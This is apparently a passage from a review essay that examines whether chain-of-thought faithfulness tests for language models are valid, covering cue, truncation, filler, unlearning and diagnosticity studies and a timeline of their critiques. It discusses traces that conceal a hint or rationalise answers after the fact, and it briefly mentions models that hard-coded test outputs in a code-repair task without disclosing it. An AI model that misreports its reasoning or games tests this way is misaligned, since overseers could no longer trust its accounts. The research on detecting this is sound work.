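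Reading the traces leaves a similar doubt. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health but wrote that the main benefit was often "aesthetic services or stress reduction". After training, it linked the spa trip to rest, which the question had described as healthy. The new trace supports the answer better, but so would a better rationalisation. Sun and colleagues say that they measure whether the metrics agree and do not verify that any of them is valid.

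### Metrics that rank two models in opposite orders

Jia and colleagues built metrics for their three properties of a trace: sufficiency, completeness and necessity. They measure sufficiency by giving the trace to a separate model and calculating how uncertain that model remains about the answer. For necessity they have two metrics. One blocks the model's access to the trace C when it answers, and measures how far the answer probabilities move from their usual values, given the prompt P:

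KL-Nec = D_KL[ p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) ].

The other blocks nothing. It calculates g_t, which is how strongly the model's answer would respond to a tiny change in token t, and takes the share that belongs to the trace:

Grad-Nec = (sum of g_t over the trace) / (sum of g_t over the prompt, trace and answer).

Two corresponding metrics measure completeness, and lower values are better for both. KL-DE blocks the prompt instead of the trace, and Grad-DE measures the prompt's share of the sensitivity.

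Qwen3-8B scored below DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on KL-Nec, although it acknowledged hints far more often. The sufficiency metric and both gradient metrics favoured Qwen3-8B, as Jia and colleagues had predicted. They conclude that KL-Nec is biased and that it is an unreliable measure of direction when used alone. They also found that KL-DE is hard to interpret when a model is almost certain of its answer, because the score then varies with the remaining uncertainty.

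The reversal may have another cause. If a trace reads "The professor says B, so I choose B", blocking the trace leaves the professor's opinion in the prompt, and the model can still choose B. An open acknowledgement may therefore be a sign that the model needs its trace less. In that case, KL-Nec could be measuring necessity correctly, and the mistake would be expecting it to rise with acknowledgement. This would not explain why Grad-Nec, which is meant to measure the same property, ranked the models the other way.

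Other results from the same study show more agreement. In a code-repair task, models earned full reward for passing a few visible tests and learned to hard-code the expected outputs. With standard training, their traces almost never disclosed this. Three of the four alternative training methods made disclosure much more common and also reduced the answer's direct dependence on the prompt, as measured by Grad-DE, while the fourth did neither.

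Wang and colleagues compared six older scores with their own causal metric, which removes the internal features shared by a direct answer and an answer after a trace. They tested one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on one set of questions, LogiQA. Their metric's rank correlation was about 0.10 with the tests that alter the trace and 0.25 with the unlearning test, where 1 means two scores order the traces identically and 0 means they are unrelated. The width of the confidence intervals implies that they ran the unlearning test on only about 100 questions, so its true correlation with their metric could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.43.

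The correlation with the circuit-based unfaithfulness score of Shen and colleagues was 0.30. A higher circuit score means a less faithful trace, so this is mild disagreement unless Wang and colleagues reversed the score's sign, which they do not mention. They say low correlations are expected because each metric examines a different dimension of faithfulness, but a metric that measured nothing relevant would also have low correlations.

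The gap between the average scores in the same comparison, 0.65 for truncation and 0.22 for unlearning, means little because one is a change in probability and the other is a share of steps. Truncation and filler do use the same scale, and their averages were almost identical (0.647 and 0.648). Both remove the end of the trace, where a model usually states its answer, so they are nearly the same test.

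### Why the tests disagree

Some disagreements come from different notions of faithfulness, and better experiments would not remove them. The cue test checks whether a trace discloses an influence, while the filler test checks whether the model needed the trace. Jia and colleagues call their three properties logically independent, and a trace can be necessary but still omit part of the prompt that mattered. The same split can occur within a single test. Young argues that a classifier designed to detect any mention of the hint and one designed to detect its influence measure different constructs, and that the gap between them "is not measurement error".

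Tests also score different cases. The unlearning test covers only traces that the model didn't need, and most of these fail the filler test. Of Llama-3.2-3B's 745 traces in the rescoring study, 443 failed the filler test and 400 qualified for the unlearning test. The two groups must be largely the same traces, so few traces could have passed both tests, however faithful they were.

At most 606 of the 745 traces (81%) passed at least one of the two tests, assuming that none passed both. For gemma, the upper limit is 42%. Passing at least one of two tests is a lenient standard. The unlearning test would have this restriction even if the unlearning were flawless, so the overlap would stay small unless someone redesigned the test to accept the missing cases.

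Cut-offs cause a more superficial kind of disagreement, because a yes-or-no rule misses any effect too small to change the answer. Sun and colleagues report that about 95% of traces that pass the unlearning test also count as faithful on the tests that alter the trace, which seems to conflict with the rescoring study. Much of the difference is probably because the rescoring study used a yes-or-no filler test and Sun and colleagues used continuous scores.

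The scoring rule matters more for some tests than for others. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which studies traces in different languages, scored the same alterations in three ways and found correlations of at least 0.67 between the three sets of scores. Agreement between models was much lower, at 0.10 to 0.52. So for tests that alter the trace, conclusions may depend more on the model than on the scoring rule. If measurements were perfect, publishing the underlying scores would remove conflicts that come only from cut-offs.

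Noise from small samples, judge-model errors and accidental damage from unlearning would disappear too. Llama-3-8B's unlearning figure, for example, is based on only nine black-squares traces. Sun and colleagues calculated 50 confidence intervals for each of the two sets of questions, and 43 of the 50 excluded zero both times. They calculated these intervals by resampling the test questions, so the intervals don't measure how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

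### Several properties, or some tests that fail

Many researchers conclude that faithfulness has several parts and that each test measures one or more of them. Sun and colleagues say that the tests that alter the trace measure related but distinct properties, and Sun argues in a doctoral thesis that no single metric is sufficient across all tasks. The spider example shows that tests can, in principle, measure different parts of faithfulness. The training results are also consistent with this view, since gains on one metric spread to another more often than chance would predict but far from always.

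However, if every disagreement is taken as a sign that the tests measure different dimensions of faithfulness, no result could count against a test. Comparing tests of the same property avoids this problem, and some of those tests also disagree. Two metrics of necessity, KL-Nec and Grad-Nec, ranked the same two models in opposite orders. Truncation and error insertion are both meant to detect post-hoc reasoning, but when Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a model answer subquestions in one text, the error-insertion score tripled and the truncation score hardly changed. Different notions of faithfulness do not explain these conflicts, so at least some of these metrics respond to something other than the property they are meant to measure.

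Two tests can agree because they share a flaw, so agreement does not prove that they are valid. If a model is unsure of its answer, almost any disturbance may change that answer, whether the experimenter cuts the trace, inserts an error or erases a step from the weights. Training that made a model less sure of its answers could therefore raise its scores on all of these tests. This may partly explain the positive relation that Sun and colleagues found.

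*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* provides some evidence from outside the tests by training classifiers on models' activations to recognise unfaithful traces. Traces made unfaithful by instruction were the easiest to recognise in all seven models, but classifiers trained on them did not work on traces that annotators had labelled unfaithful. Classifiers trained on traces from a cue test did work on the labelled traces in some settings. This suggests that traces that don't mention a hint share something with those that annotators call unfaithful, although annotators cannot see a model's internal reasoning and may partly be judging plausibility.

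Each explanation probably applies to different tests. The cue and filler tests measure different things, so they would often disagree even if both worked perfectly, but the conflict between the two necessity metrics suggests that at least one of them is faulty. Comparing tests with each other cannot show which one is faulty, so they have to be checked against traces whose faithfulness is already known.

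## Do the tests pass when the truth is known?

Researchers can't directly check whether an ordinary trace is faithful, so to evaluate a test they must find or build cases where they already know the answer. Some have edited a model's knowledge so that a given explanation must be false for that model. Others have asked people to label traces by hand, or designed tasks whose output shows which steps must have taken place. Each approach depends on an assumption that may be wrong, and a bad score overturns a test only if that assumption holds.

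### Diagnosticity

The usual measure for such checks comes from work on explanations that give each word of an input an importance score. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, noticed that metrics for these explanations contradicted one another. For the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", one metric ranked the explanation from a method called LIME as the best of four, and another ranked it as the worst. To decide which metrics to trust, they defined diagnosticity as the probability that a metric F prefers the more faithful of two explanations, u and v:

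D(F) = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v).

Estimating this requires pairs of explanations in which we already know which one is more faithful, but that is what is in dispute. Chan and colleagues called this a paradox and instead used pairs in which u was very likely more faithful than v. They produced u with established explanation methods and v by giving every word a random score. They proved that if the assumption about u is wrong in a share ε of the pairs, the estimate is off by at most ε.

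The best metric overall measures how far the prediction's probability falls when the important words are removed. Its diagnosticity was 77% on one type of model and 76% on another. A yes-or-no metric, which checks whether removing the single most important word changes the prediction, scored 8% and 10%. It scored below the 50% expected from guessing because the prediction rarely changed, so the random explanation usually tied with the one it was compared against, and ties counted as failures.

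Comparing explanations with random scores is a weak test, because a metric could pass it and still be unable to tell a true explanation from a convincing false one. The test is also partly circular, because one of the methods that produced the better explanations removes words and records the change in probability, as the best metric does.

### Editing a fact so that one explanation must be false

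Random text would not pass as a written explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava created unfaithful explanations by editing models' knowledge. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", for example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital and another copy to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "No". The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the Berlin copy and unfaithful for the London copy. A good metric should score this explanation above the one that names London when it is applied to the Berlin copy.

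Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs that a metric ranks correctly. In the published version,

D(F) = the average over pairs of d,

where d is 1 if the faithful explanation scores higher, 0.5 if the two scores are equal and 0 if the unfaithful one scores higher.

Zaman and Srivastava built four tasks in this way: fact-checking, analogies, counting and multi-step questions. In one counting question, the model has to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is 2. If an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture, the answer is still 2, but now because the countertop and the kiwifruit are the fruits.

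A drawback of this design is that an answer of 2 to the counting question doesn't show that the edit worked, because a model that ignored the edit would also answer 2. On the Paris question, an unedited model would answer "Yes", so a "No" is a sign that the edit worked.

In most of the experiments, the researchers put the new fact in the prompt and told the model to use it, rather than changing the model's weights. They also supplied the explanations, because the models' own explanations did not always mention the edited fact.

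### Two versions of the results

In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, Zaman and Srivastava concluded that all the metrics they tested "often fail to surpass a random baseline". In the version they published at EMNLP that November, the filler test was the most reliable metric overall. The table covers the metrics that apply to reasoning traces, and each cell shows the February score followed by the November score for Qwen2.5-7B (Qwen) or Gemma-2-9B (Gemma).

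| Metric and model | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation, Qwen | 0.752 / 0.756 | 0.501 / 0.534 | 0.468 / 0.566 | 0.490 / 0.468 |
| Truncation, Gemma | 0.416 / 0.838 | 0.300 / 0.859 | 0.286 / 0.724 | 0.465 / 0.435 |
| Filler, Qwen | 0.824 / 0.828 | 0.554 / 0.561 | 0.432 / 0.630 | 0.515 / 0.682 |
| Filler, Gemma | 0.280 / 0.893 | 0.551 / 0.810 | 0.266 / 0.843 | 0.470 / 0.585 |
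| Error insertion, Qwen | 0.493 / 0.534 | 0.580 / 0.590 | 0.579 / 0.614 | 0.440 / 0.542 |
| Error insertion, Gemma | 0.405 / 0.427 | 0.599 / 0.639 | 0.417 / 0.579 | 0.550 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrase, Qwen | 0.561 / 0.556 | 0.561 / 0.535 | 0.609 / 0.425 | 0.510 / 0.448 |
| Paraphrase, Gemma | 0.563 / 0.525 | 0.509 / 0.430 | 0.581 / 0.385 | 0.535 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP, Qwen | 0.559 / 0.559 | 0.318 / 0.318 | 0.539 / 0.539 | 0.490 / 0.442 |
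| CC-SHAP, Gemma | 0.598 / 0.598 | 0.939 / 0.939 | 0.506 / 0.506 | 0.540 / 0.488 |

In the February version, the paraphrase test was the most reliable metric, significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight measurements. In the November version, the filler test was significantly above 0.5 in all eight. The models and tasks had the same names and descriptions in both versions, and most of the difference comes from scoring.

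One change was how the test scored ties, where a metric gives both explanations the same score. The February version gave no credit for a tie, and the November version gave half a point. This mainly affected yes-or-no metrics. Simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer, rose from 0.013 to 0.501 on Qwen's fact-checking questions. It had looked far worse than chance in February because its ties earned no credit.

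The other change is in how shifts in probability are scored. The February version used the absolute size of the shift, while the November version counted only a fall as evidence of faithfulness. In an invented example, the Berlin copy gives "No" a probability of 0.95 after the explanation that names Berlin, 0.60 after the one that names London, and 0.85 after a row of dots. Replacing the Berlin explanation with dots lowers the probability by 0.10, and replacing the London explanation raises it by 0.25. The London explanation therefore scores higher by absolute size (0.25 against 0.10), but the Berlin explanation scores higher when a rise counts as negative (0.10 against −0.25).

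This choice can reverse a result. On counting questions with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the filler test's score rose from 0.084 to 0.903, while the paraphrase test's fell from 0.936 to 0.137. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a rise in the answer's probability should not count in favour of an explanation. That is reasonable for tests that destroy the explanation's content, but less so for the paraphrase test. Rewording a faithful explanation should not change the answer's probability, so a rise is as suspicious as a fall.

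Scoring doesn't explain all the differences between the two versions. The CC-SHAP scores are identical in both for three tasks but differ for the multi-step questions, so something else about that task must have changed.

The November version also dropped the counterfactual-edit test, which had scored 0.000 throughout the February version. That test requires the model to write a new explanation for an edited question, so nobody can run it on a ready-made pair. Because cue tests have the same requirement, this standard provides no evidence about them.

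### Why the filler test did well

The filler test's success probably has little to do with filler. In the Berlin example, the probability after the dots is 0.85 for both explanations, because the dots replace whichever explanation was there. It cancels out when one compares the two scores:

(0.95 − 0.85) − (0.60 − 0.85) = 0.95 − 0.60.

If both explanations lead to the same answer, the comparison depends only on how probable that answer was before the dots were inserted. A metric that measured only the model's confidence in the answer after the explanation would rank the two explanations the same way.

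Zaman and Srivastava's own results fit this account. They replaced the whole explanation with just three symbols (dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks). Qwen's score was 0.948 on fact-checking and 0.786 on analogies, whichever kind of symbol they used. They inferred that the models respond similarly to different symbols, but the scores would match even if the responses differed. In the original form of the test, the number of dots depends on the explanation's length, so the cancellation is only approximate and the scores vary more.

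The experiment therefore shows that a model is usually more confident in its answer after an explanation that agrees with its edited facts than after one that contradicts them. It does not show that the filler test can detect whether a model used its trace, because a fluent rationalisation of the professor's hint could leave the model just as confident.

Zaman and Srivastava later relied on this result when they rescored traces that had failed the cue test, but they used yes-or-no scoring. In the November paper, yes-or-no scoring with repeated dots had a diagnosticity between 0.444 and 0.500. The February figures gave no credit for ties. If both sets of figures came from the same runs, comparing them implies that the yes-or-no version ranked about 5% of the counting pairs correctly and 16% wrongly, and tied on the other 79%.

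### Whether the edits worked

An explanation is false of the edited model only if the edit worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring how predictable each explanation was to the model, assuming that the faithful one should be more predictable. It was in nearly all the fact-checking pairs, but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs. This may be because the new facts in the analogies contradicted well-known ones about capital cities. Zaman and Srivastava call their analogy results unreliable, so CC-SHAP's score of 0.939, the highest in the table, can't be relied on.

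They also repeated three of the tasks, editing Qwen's weights instead of putting facts in the prompt. On counting questions, these edits worked better than the prompt edits according to the predictability check, but the filler test's score fell from 0.630 to 0.496. The filler test scored 0.498 on fact-checking, where the weight edits had often failed. When the models wrote their own explanations, the filler test scored between 0.485 and 0.528, and the paraphrase test did best.

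The November results are therefore too fragile to show that the filler test works, and the February results depend too much on scoring to overturn the other tests. The idea behind the standard is still good, because where the edit works, an explanation that names London is false of the Berlin copy. But the two explanations in a pair differ only in a stated fact. Neither has to be post-hoc or omit a decisive influence, so a metric could pass without being able to detect these failures, which matter most in practice.

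### Labels from human readers

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the group that later built the circuit-based detector, used human judgements of traces that models had actually written. The group collected more than 1,000 traces from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two specialists in language-model reasoning separately labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful, then discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve.

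Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject. These are the final figures, measured after the discussion, so they are weak evidence that two people working alone would agree.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal reasoning is unobservable, so they had the annotators look for visible signs of unfaithfulness. The most common sign was skipped steps (24%). They classed about 42% of the unfaithful traces as post-hoc reasoning and 58% as "spurious reasoning chains", whose steps look coherent but do not connect properly to the question or the answer. Placing a trace in the second category is close to judging whether its reasoning is sound. If a model really leapt from one idea to another and its trace showed the leap, the trace would be faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, but the annotators might label it unfaithful.

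The researchers then compared eleven ways of detecting unfaithful traces. The table averages each method's published F1 scores over 16 combinations of model and subject. Three methods need the model's probabilities, so their averages cover only the eight combinations with the two open models.

| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32 |
| Predictability of the text (open models only) | 37 |
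| Shuffling the answer options | 34 |
| Removing steps | 36 |
| Paraphrase | 40 |
| Truncation | 41 |
| Error insertion | 45 |
| Information gain (open models only) | 38 |
| Answer tracing (open models only) | 47 |
| Judge model, step by step | 55 |
| Judge model, whole trace | 62 |

Random guessing is a lenient baseline for F1. Labelling every trace as unfaithful would score about 49 on the whole collection, by the label counts in the paper. Only the two judges clearly beat that, though the comparison is rough because the 49 is a pooled figure and the other scores are averages. A judge had the best score in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was Gemini's biology traces, where removing steps scored 67 and the better judge scored 43.

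The judges had an advantage over the other methods because a judge model reads the same text as the annotators and can look for the same visible signs. A high score therefore shows that the judge agrees with careful human readers, but not that either is right about the model being judged.

### Why a solved problem can look unfaithful

In July 2026, an audit of these labels, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined a continuous step-removal metric. For a trace with T steps and the answer a, the score is

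S = (1/T) · Σ |P(a | whole trace) − P(a | trace without step i)|, summed over i = 1 to T.

A high score means the answer depends on many of the written steps, which should indicate a faithful trace. But across 633 traces, unfaithful traces tended to score higher than faithful ones (AUROC 0.349). A similar score, based on how much the answer probabilities shift as each step is added, had an AUROC of 0.374. This second score is close to the truncation test.

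The audit compared these metrics with a rule that calls a trace unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong. The rule scored 0.696, higher than any of the metrics, though using it requires knowing the right answers. GPT-4o-mini, which was given the question and the trace but not the right answer, scored higher still.

| Detector | All traces | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal (633 traces) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
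| Wrong answer alone (633 traces) | 0.696 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini (same 633 traces) | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o-mini (all 1,303 labelled traces) | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The judge was much better at spotting unfaithful traces that ended in right answers than those that ended in wrong ones. The AUROC of 0.679 is somewhat inflated because it pools four models with different rates of unfaithfulness. Within each model, the AUROC on wrong answers was between 0.60 and 0.66. No metric was detectably better than chance on wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful traces were.

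Traces that the annotators had called faithful and that ended in right answers scored lowest on the step-removal metric, averaging 0.230, compared with 0.405 for unfaithful traces with right answers. The audit suggests that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, while a rationalised answer may depend on every sentence that supports it.

The spider question shows how this could happen. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model that counts the legs correctly gives C a probability of 0.98 after the full trace, and 0.97, 0.96 and 0.94 when the experimenter removes each step in turn. Its score is (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.02. Another model follows the professor's hint to B and justifies it by saying that spiders have six legs. It gives B a probability of 0.80 after the full trace, and 0.50, 0.60 and 0.35 with a step missing, for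 a score of about 0.32. The second trace scores as far more faithful even though it conceals the hint, while the first correctly explains how to solve the problem.

Bentham and colleagues had raised a similar objection about whole models, whose scores fell as their accuracy rose. The audit finds the same problem in single traces, and the inversion remains even among traces with right answers.

Alternatively, the metric may have correctly shown that the model did not need its steps, and the annotators may have mistaken a tidy post-hoc trace for a faithful one. Question difficulty could also produce the inversion by itself. Shen and colleagues found that annotators called 18% of traces unfaithful on easy logic questions and 38% on hard ones, and a model probably depends more on its written steps when a question is hard. Traces on hard questions would then look more faithful by the metric and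 less faithful by the labels, even if neither measured faithfulness.

The audit partly addresses this objection by repeating the comparison without human labels. It used traces in which a hint had changed the model's answer but did not appear in the text. The step-removal metric was inverted there too, so the annotators' taste in prose is not the whole explanation. However, the new labels depend on the cue test's premise that leaving out an influential hint makes a trace unfaithful. If the nudging account is right, the models may have needed the steps in these traces, and a high step-removal score would be correct.

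In one pair of traces from the audit, Llama-3.1-8B answered an algebra question wrongly without a hint, choosing E. When given a hint towards the right answer, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. A reader could not distinguish that derivation from real problem-solving by its text alone.

### Labels that changed

The standard's released data give each trace a code from 1 to 4, which shows both whether the answer was right and whether the trace was faithful. *Two Regimes* reports that codes 1 and 2 belong to wrong answers and codes 3 and 4 to right ones, but that the documentation had this reversed. The audit checked this by comparing the stored answers with the correct ones and by reproducing the original paper's accuracy figures.

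Someone reported the problem on the project's public issue tracker on 9 July 2026, and the maintainers corrected the documentation on 27 July. The labels were correct, and the benchmark's published results are unaffected. But anyone who followed the documentation would have swapped right and wrong answers and reached the opposite conclusion about where the metrics work.

The number of traces in each group also differs between the paper and the released data.

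| Group | Paper | Released data |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, faithful | 189 | 281 |
| Wrong answer, unfaithful | 204 | 233 |
| Right answer, faithful | 605 | 682 |
| Right answer, unfaithful | 185 | 107 |
| Total | 1,183 | 1,303 |

New traces cannot explain all of this, because the number of unfaithful traces with right answers fell by 78 while the total rose by 120. Either some labels changed or some traces were removed.

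The difference between the released data and the paper's counts affects the audit's main finding. In the released data, 69% of unfaithful traces and 29% of faithful ones ended in wrong answers. A rule that labels a trace unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.70, or (1 + 0.69 − 0.29) / 2. With the paper's counts, the rates are 52% and 24% and the AUROC falls to 0.64, so wrong answers would still be a sign of unfaithfulness, but a weaker one.

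Labels like these can show that a metric disagrees with careful readers, but they are not sound enough to show on their own that the metric is wrong about the model.

### Tasks whose output reveals the steps

Experimenters can avoid both knowledge edits and human readers by designing a task whose output shows which steps the model must have carried out. In an invented example, a game has a red rule that gives 61 points for a certain position and a blue rule that gives 74. A model that answers 74 has almost certainly applied the blue rule, so if its trace describes the red rule instead, the trace is false.

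Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva took this kind of approach in *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness* (May 2026). *Two Regimes* cites their work as concurrent evidence against metrics that alter the trace. These metrics had AUROCs below chance when compared with ground truth built into the data. The audit had found the same inversion with human labels, and the two results support each other because annotators cannot have caused both.

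One weakness of such a standard is that the output can show that a step took place, but not whether it took place in the written trace or only in the model's activations. Suppose the model applies the blue rule silently, settles on 74 and then describes the blue rule accurately. The trace would be faithful by this standard but would fail a test that alters its text, because the model did not need the trace to reach 74.

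The designer must also rule out guesses and shortcuts. A model might reach 74 by a route nobody foresaw, just as a model can pick C in the spider question from memory. Tasks simple enough to exclude every other route may have little in common with the long, open-ended problems whose traces people most want to read. A test that fails on these simple tasks could still work elsewhere, but its defenders would have to explain why it fails where the truth is clearest.

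Despite these limits, a constructed task provides the strongest evidence for overturning a test meant to detect false descriptions of reasoning, because it does not depend on an edit that may have failed or on a reader who cannot see the model's computation. It provides much weaker evidence against a test meant only to measure whether the model needed its trace.

### Comparing explanations and comparing questions

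Truncation did fairly well on several of the edited-fact tasks in November, reaching 0.838 on fact-checking with Gemma, but closely related scores did worse than chance on the labelled traces. These results need not conflict, because they come from different comparisons.

Diagnosticity compares two explanations of the same answer from the same model, so the difficulty of the question and the model's ability to answer without an explanation are the same for both. An AUROC over a labelled collection compares traces from many questions. If a score depends on how easily the model can answer unaided, it will vary with the question, and that variation can hide or reverse any effect of faithfulness.

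People usually want to compare across questions or models. A user needs to know which of several traces to trust, and a developer wants to know whether a new model is more faithful than the last. Success on pairs with the same question gives little support for either use. It is more relevant to the training method Sun and colleagues used, in which a metric ranks 40 traces for a single question, though those traces differ in many ways besides one edited fact.

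The step-removal metric has the worst record at detecting unfaithful traces in a mixed collection. It did worse than chance against human labels and against labels based on hints, and metrics in the same family did worse than chance on constructed data. Each of these standards can be disputed, but they have different weaknesses, so it is reasonable to regard the metric as overturned for this purpose. It may still measure how much an answer depends on the written steps, since the score should be low when a model can answer without them.

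## How long each test stood before it was revised or overturned

The strongest evidence against the step-removal metric came in July 2026, three years after Lanham and colleagues posted the tests it is based on. Critics first objected to other tests within months. In the table below, a critique is an argument against a test by other authors, even if it is only a paragraph in a paper on another subject. A repaired version keeps the idea but changes the procedure or the scoring. A failed validation is a poor result against an independent standard. The numbers in brackets are calendar months since the first posting. The last two rows are standards for checking tests.

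| Test or standard | First posted | First critique | First repaired version | First failed validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual-edit test | May 2023 | Nov 2023 (6) | 2024 (8–19) | Feb 2025 (21) |
| Cue test | May 2023 | Nov 2023 (6) | Jan 2025 (20) | None known |
| Truncation test | July 2023 | Nov 2023 (4) | Feb 2024 (7) | Feb 2025 (19) |
| Error-insertion, filler and paraphrase tests | July 2023 | Nov 2023 (4) | Feb 2025 (19) | Feb 2025 (19) |
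| CC-SHAP | Nov 2023 | Feb 2025 (15) | None known | Feb 2025 (15) |
| Unlearning test (FUR) | Feb 2025 | May 2026 (15) | May 2026 (15) | July 2026 (17), in part |
| FaithCoT-Bench | Oct 2025 | July 2026 (9) | By May 2026 (7) | None known |
| Causal diagnosticity | Feb 2025 | None known | Nov 2025 (9) | None known |

The first critique in each of the top four rows comes from *On Measuring Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 13 November 2023), which examined the existing tests one by one. Parcalabescu and Frank argued, for example, that a model should not be expected to mention a cue it has not recognised. They also pointed out that tests that alter the trace assume the model needs it, although Lanham and colleagues had found that traces barely improved accuracy.

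The four February 2025 entries in the last column also come from one source, the first version of the diagnosticity study by Zaman and Srivastava. They mark the first report of a failure. The November version reversed some of these results, and the paraphrase test had mostly beaten chance even in the February version.

### The typical wait and its limits

The four tests from Lanham and colleagues came from one paper, so it is fairer to count them as one proposal, which leaves seven in total. Critiques of six appeared after 4, 6, 6, 9, 15 and 15 months, and causal diagnosticity has gone 22 months without a known critique. The median is 9 months, and the range is 4 to at least 22. Without the two standards, the median falls to 6 months.

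These figures depend heavily on what counts as a critique. Lanham and colleagues themselves warned that a model might react oddly to unfamiliar text, so the wait for their tests was zero if an author's own caveat counts. Parcalabescu and Frank criticized the tests in a paragraph after four months, and Bentham and colleagues devoted a whole paper to the comparison of answers with and without a trace after seven. If only papers devoted to a test count, the wait for the cue test grows from 6 months to 31, because the first such paper was Zaman and Srivastava's of 28 December 2025, although critics had already written about the test on forums. By the same standard, the median for all seven proposals rises to about a year and a half.

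The time a test stands seems to have grown, from 4–6 months for the tests of 2023 to 15 months for CC-SHAP and FUR. This is only weak evidence that the field has become less critical. The early intervals are short because one paper happened to cover all the early tests at once, and the CC-SHAP figure may be too long. Yeo and colleagues first posted their rival metric in 2024, and if that version already contained their objections to existing tests, CC-SHAP stood for 13 months or less.

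Seven proposals are too few for a stable median. The younger ones have also had less time to fail. FaithCoT-Bench is 14 months old, so it could not have shown a wait of 15 months. Popular tests attract more critics, so a short wait may reflect heavy use more than a bad design, and a test that nobody adopts can stand indefinitely. Critiques in other papers' related-work sections are easy to miss, so the first critique of any test may have appeared earlier than the date in the third column.

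Lanham and colleagues' paper still has only one version, dated 17 July 2023, so other people made every repair to its tests. Tutek and colleagues posted four versions of the FUR paper between 20 February and 13 December 2025, all before the first outside critique in the table.

### Which tests were overturned

Critics have narrowed or modified most of these tests. The step-removal metric, a scoring rule, is the clearest candidate for "overturned", but only when used to pick out unfaithful traces from a mixed collection.

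| Test or standard | Verdict | Grounds for disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual-edit test | Revised | It is also restricted if it measures only self-consistency |
| Cue test | Restricted to whether a trace discloses an influence | There is no restriction if faithfulness requires completeness |
| Truncation test | Revised, then restricted to dependence on the written steps | A close relative did worse than chance on labelled traces |
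| Error-insertion test | Revised | Many users still record only the final answer |
| Filler test | Restricted | The 2023 form still answers its original question |
| Paraphrase test | Unsettled | Its validation results reverse with the scoring rule |
| CC-SHAP | Restricted by its own authors from the start | Near-chance results on most tasks could count as overturning it |
| Unlearning test (FUR) | Revised | Much of its score survives when the erased text is irrelevant |
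| FaithCoT-Bench | Revised | The correction of July 2026 changed only the documentation |
| Causal diagnosticity | Revised | Its main conclusion changed, so the first version may count as overturned |

FUR is the hardest case to classify. Mitsuhashi and colleagues reran it on Llama-3-8B, and on average it rated 36.3% of traces as faithful. They then replaced each reasoning step to be erased with a sentence of similar length that had nothing to do with the question. The score should have fallen almost to zero, but it was 22.1%, about three-fifths of the original. When they erased the original step with its words shuffled, the score was 24.7%.

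For this model, FUR is still better described as revised than overturned, because erasing the real steps scored 9 to 19 percentage points higher than the control on all four question collections. Mitsuhashi and colleagues subtract the control score from the original score. They say it is debatable whether this removes only the side effects of unlearning, since the control may disturb the model in its own ways. The difference was much smaller for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. If it disappeared in even larger models, FUR would be overturned for them.

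The verdict on the cue test depends on a definition, so new data may never change it. In the version of their critique published in 2026 at ACL, a language processing conference, Zaman and Srivastava write that they "do not claim all CoTs are faithful", only that missing hint words do not prove a trace unfaithful.

### What critique changed in practice

In July 2026, two papers cited Zaman and Srivastava's diagnosticity study for opposite purposes. *CASE*, which presents a training method, used the filler and truncation tests as its main metrics because the study had found them among the most reliable. It reported an average faithfulness improvement of 37% over the strongest alternatives. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* cited the study as evidence that prominent metrics often fail to beat a random baseline.

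Both citations have some support. The November results favoured the filler test and left several other metrics near chance. *Two Regimes* lists the November version in its references, but its wording is close to the February abstract. *CASE* has a more serious problem, because it describes a yes-or-no filler test when the study it cites supports only the version that scores probabilities.

Sun and colleagues took more of the criticism into account in May 2026. They used continuous scores and a revised version of FUR, and left out the cue test, citing Young's work from the same year. This shows that a critique can change practice within months, at least among researchers who study the metrics.

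Older versions of the tests are still used elsewhere. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported the four tests that alter the trace alongside their own metric, even though they called those tests coarse for giving yes-or-no results. Continuous versions had been available for 19 months. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered*, posted in August 2026, applies the cue test to reasoning models.

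By September 2025 Anthropic considered none of its faithfulness tests viable, because its models rarely misbehaved in the way the tests required. This was the clearest retreat from a test, and it had little to do with criticism. Model developers may therefore abandon a test when their models rarely show the behavior it requires, whether or not the dispute over its validity has been settled.

Later citations also leave out some of what the first papers found. The blogger nostalgebraist observed in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that people often cite the original cue-test paper together with Lanham and colleagues' paper. *CASE* cites both for the claim that the faithfulness of traces is under debate, and *Two Regimes* cites both for the claim that the stated reasoning sometimes did not produce the answer. Yet Lanham and colleagues concluded in their abstract that traces can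 be faithful if the model size and task are chosen carefully. A reader who knows Lanham and colleagues' paper only from such citations would probably expect a more negative result.

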